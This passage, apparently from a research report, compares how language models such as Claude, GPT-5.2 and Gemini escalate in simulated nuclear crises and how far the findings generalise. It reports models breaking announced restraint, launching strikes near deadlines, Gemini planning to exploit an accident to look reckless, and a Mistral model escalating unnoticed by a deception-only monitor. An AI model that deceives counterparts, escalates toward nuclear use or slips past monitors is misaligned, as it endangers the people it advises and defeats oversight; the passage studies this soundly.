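| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

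Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept its word, and its opponents escalated because they expected it to hold back. Claude kept its word at low levels of conflict but usually went further than it had announced at more serious ones. When GPT-5.2 played itself, however, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, whereas Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns, after nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 thus behaved like a dove in the Hawk-Dove game, keeping the peace with a similar opponent and losing to an aggressive one.

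GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with deadlines. It used nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes with one turn left before the deadline. Gemini had dismissed its warnings as bluffs. A deadline leaves little time for retaliation and makes defeat final for a state that is behind. But the crises with deadlines also had different stakes. In one, both states' instructions included a warning that whichever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario.

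Escalation often won under the game's scoring. The score counted lost troops and weapons but not destroyed cities, so a state could win the game after a nuclear war that would have ruined it in reality. The wins therefore do not show that escalation would serve a government or anyone who used such a model as an adviser.

The simulation also included accidents. Actions at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the state responsible knew that this was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. A state could explain an accident publicly, but agents have less reason to do so when looking dangerous helps them win, and some models saw an advantage in staying silent. Gemini, for example, planned to use an accident to appear more reckless than it was. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, agents often ended a conflict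 by explaining themselves.

#### How far these results generalise

Payne ran only 21 games, so chance could have decided many of the results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a single decision in each of 151 nuclear scenarios. They gave every model each prompt five times, with the answer options in random order. In scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. If one decision varies this much, a game of many decisions could easily end differently when replayed. The large differences in Payne's results, such as GPT-5.2's between the two kinds of game, are more likely to recur than the exact rankings.

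Jensen and colleagues also found large differences between models. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

The wording of a scenario can affect escalation more than the choice of model. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland. When the description emphasised coercion, all eight escalated more, and the overall rate rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. In one of the most extreme games, a Mistral model playing the United States reached the highest escalation score but told few detectable lies, so a monitoring system that checks only for deception would have missed it. The model justified its coercive moves by appealing to legal norms.
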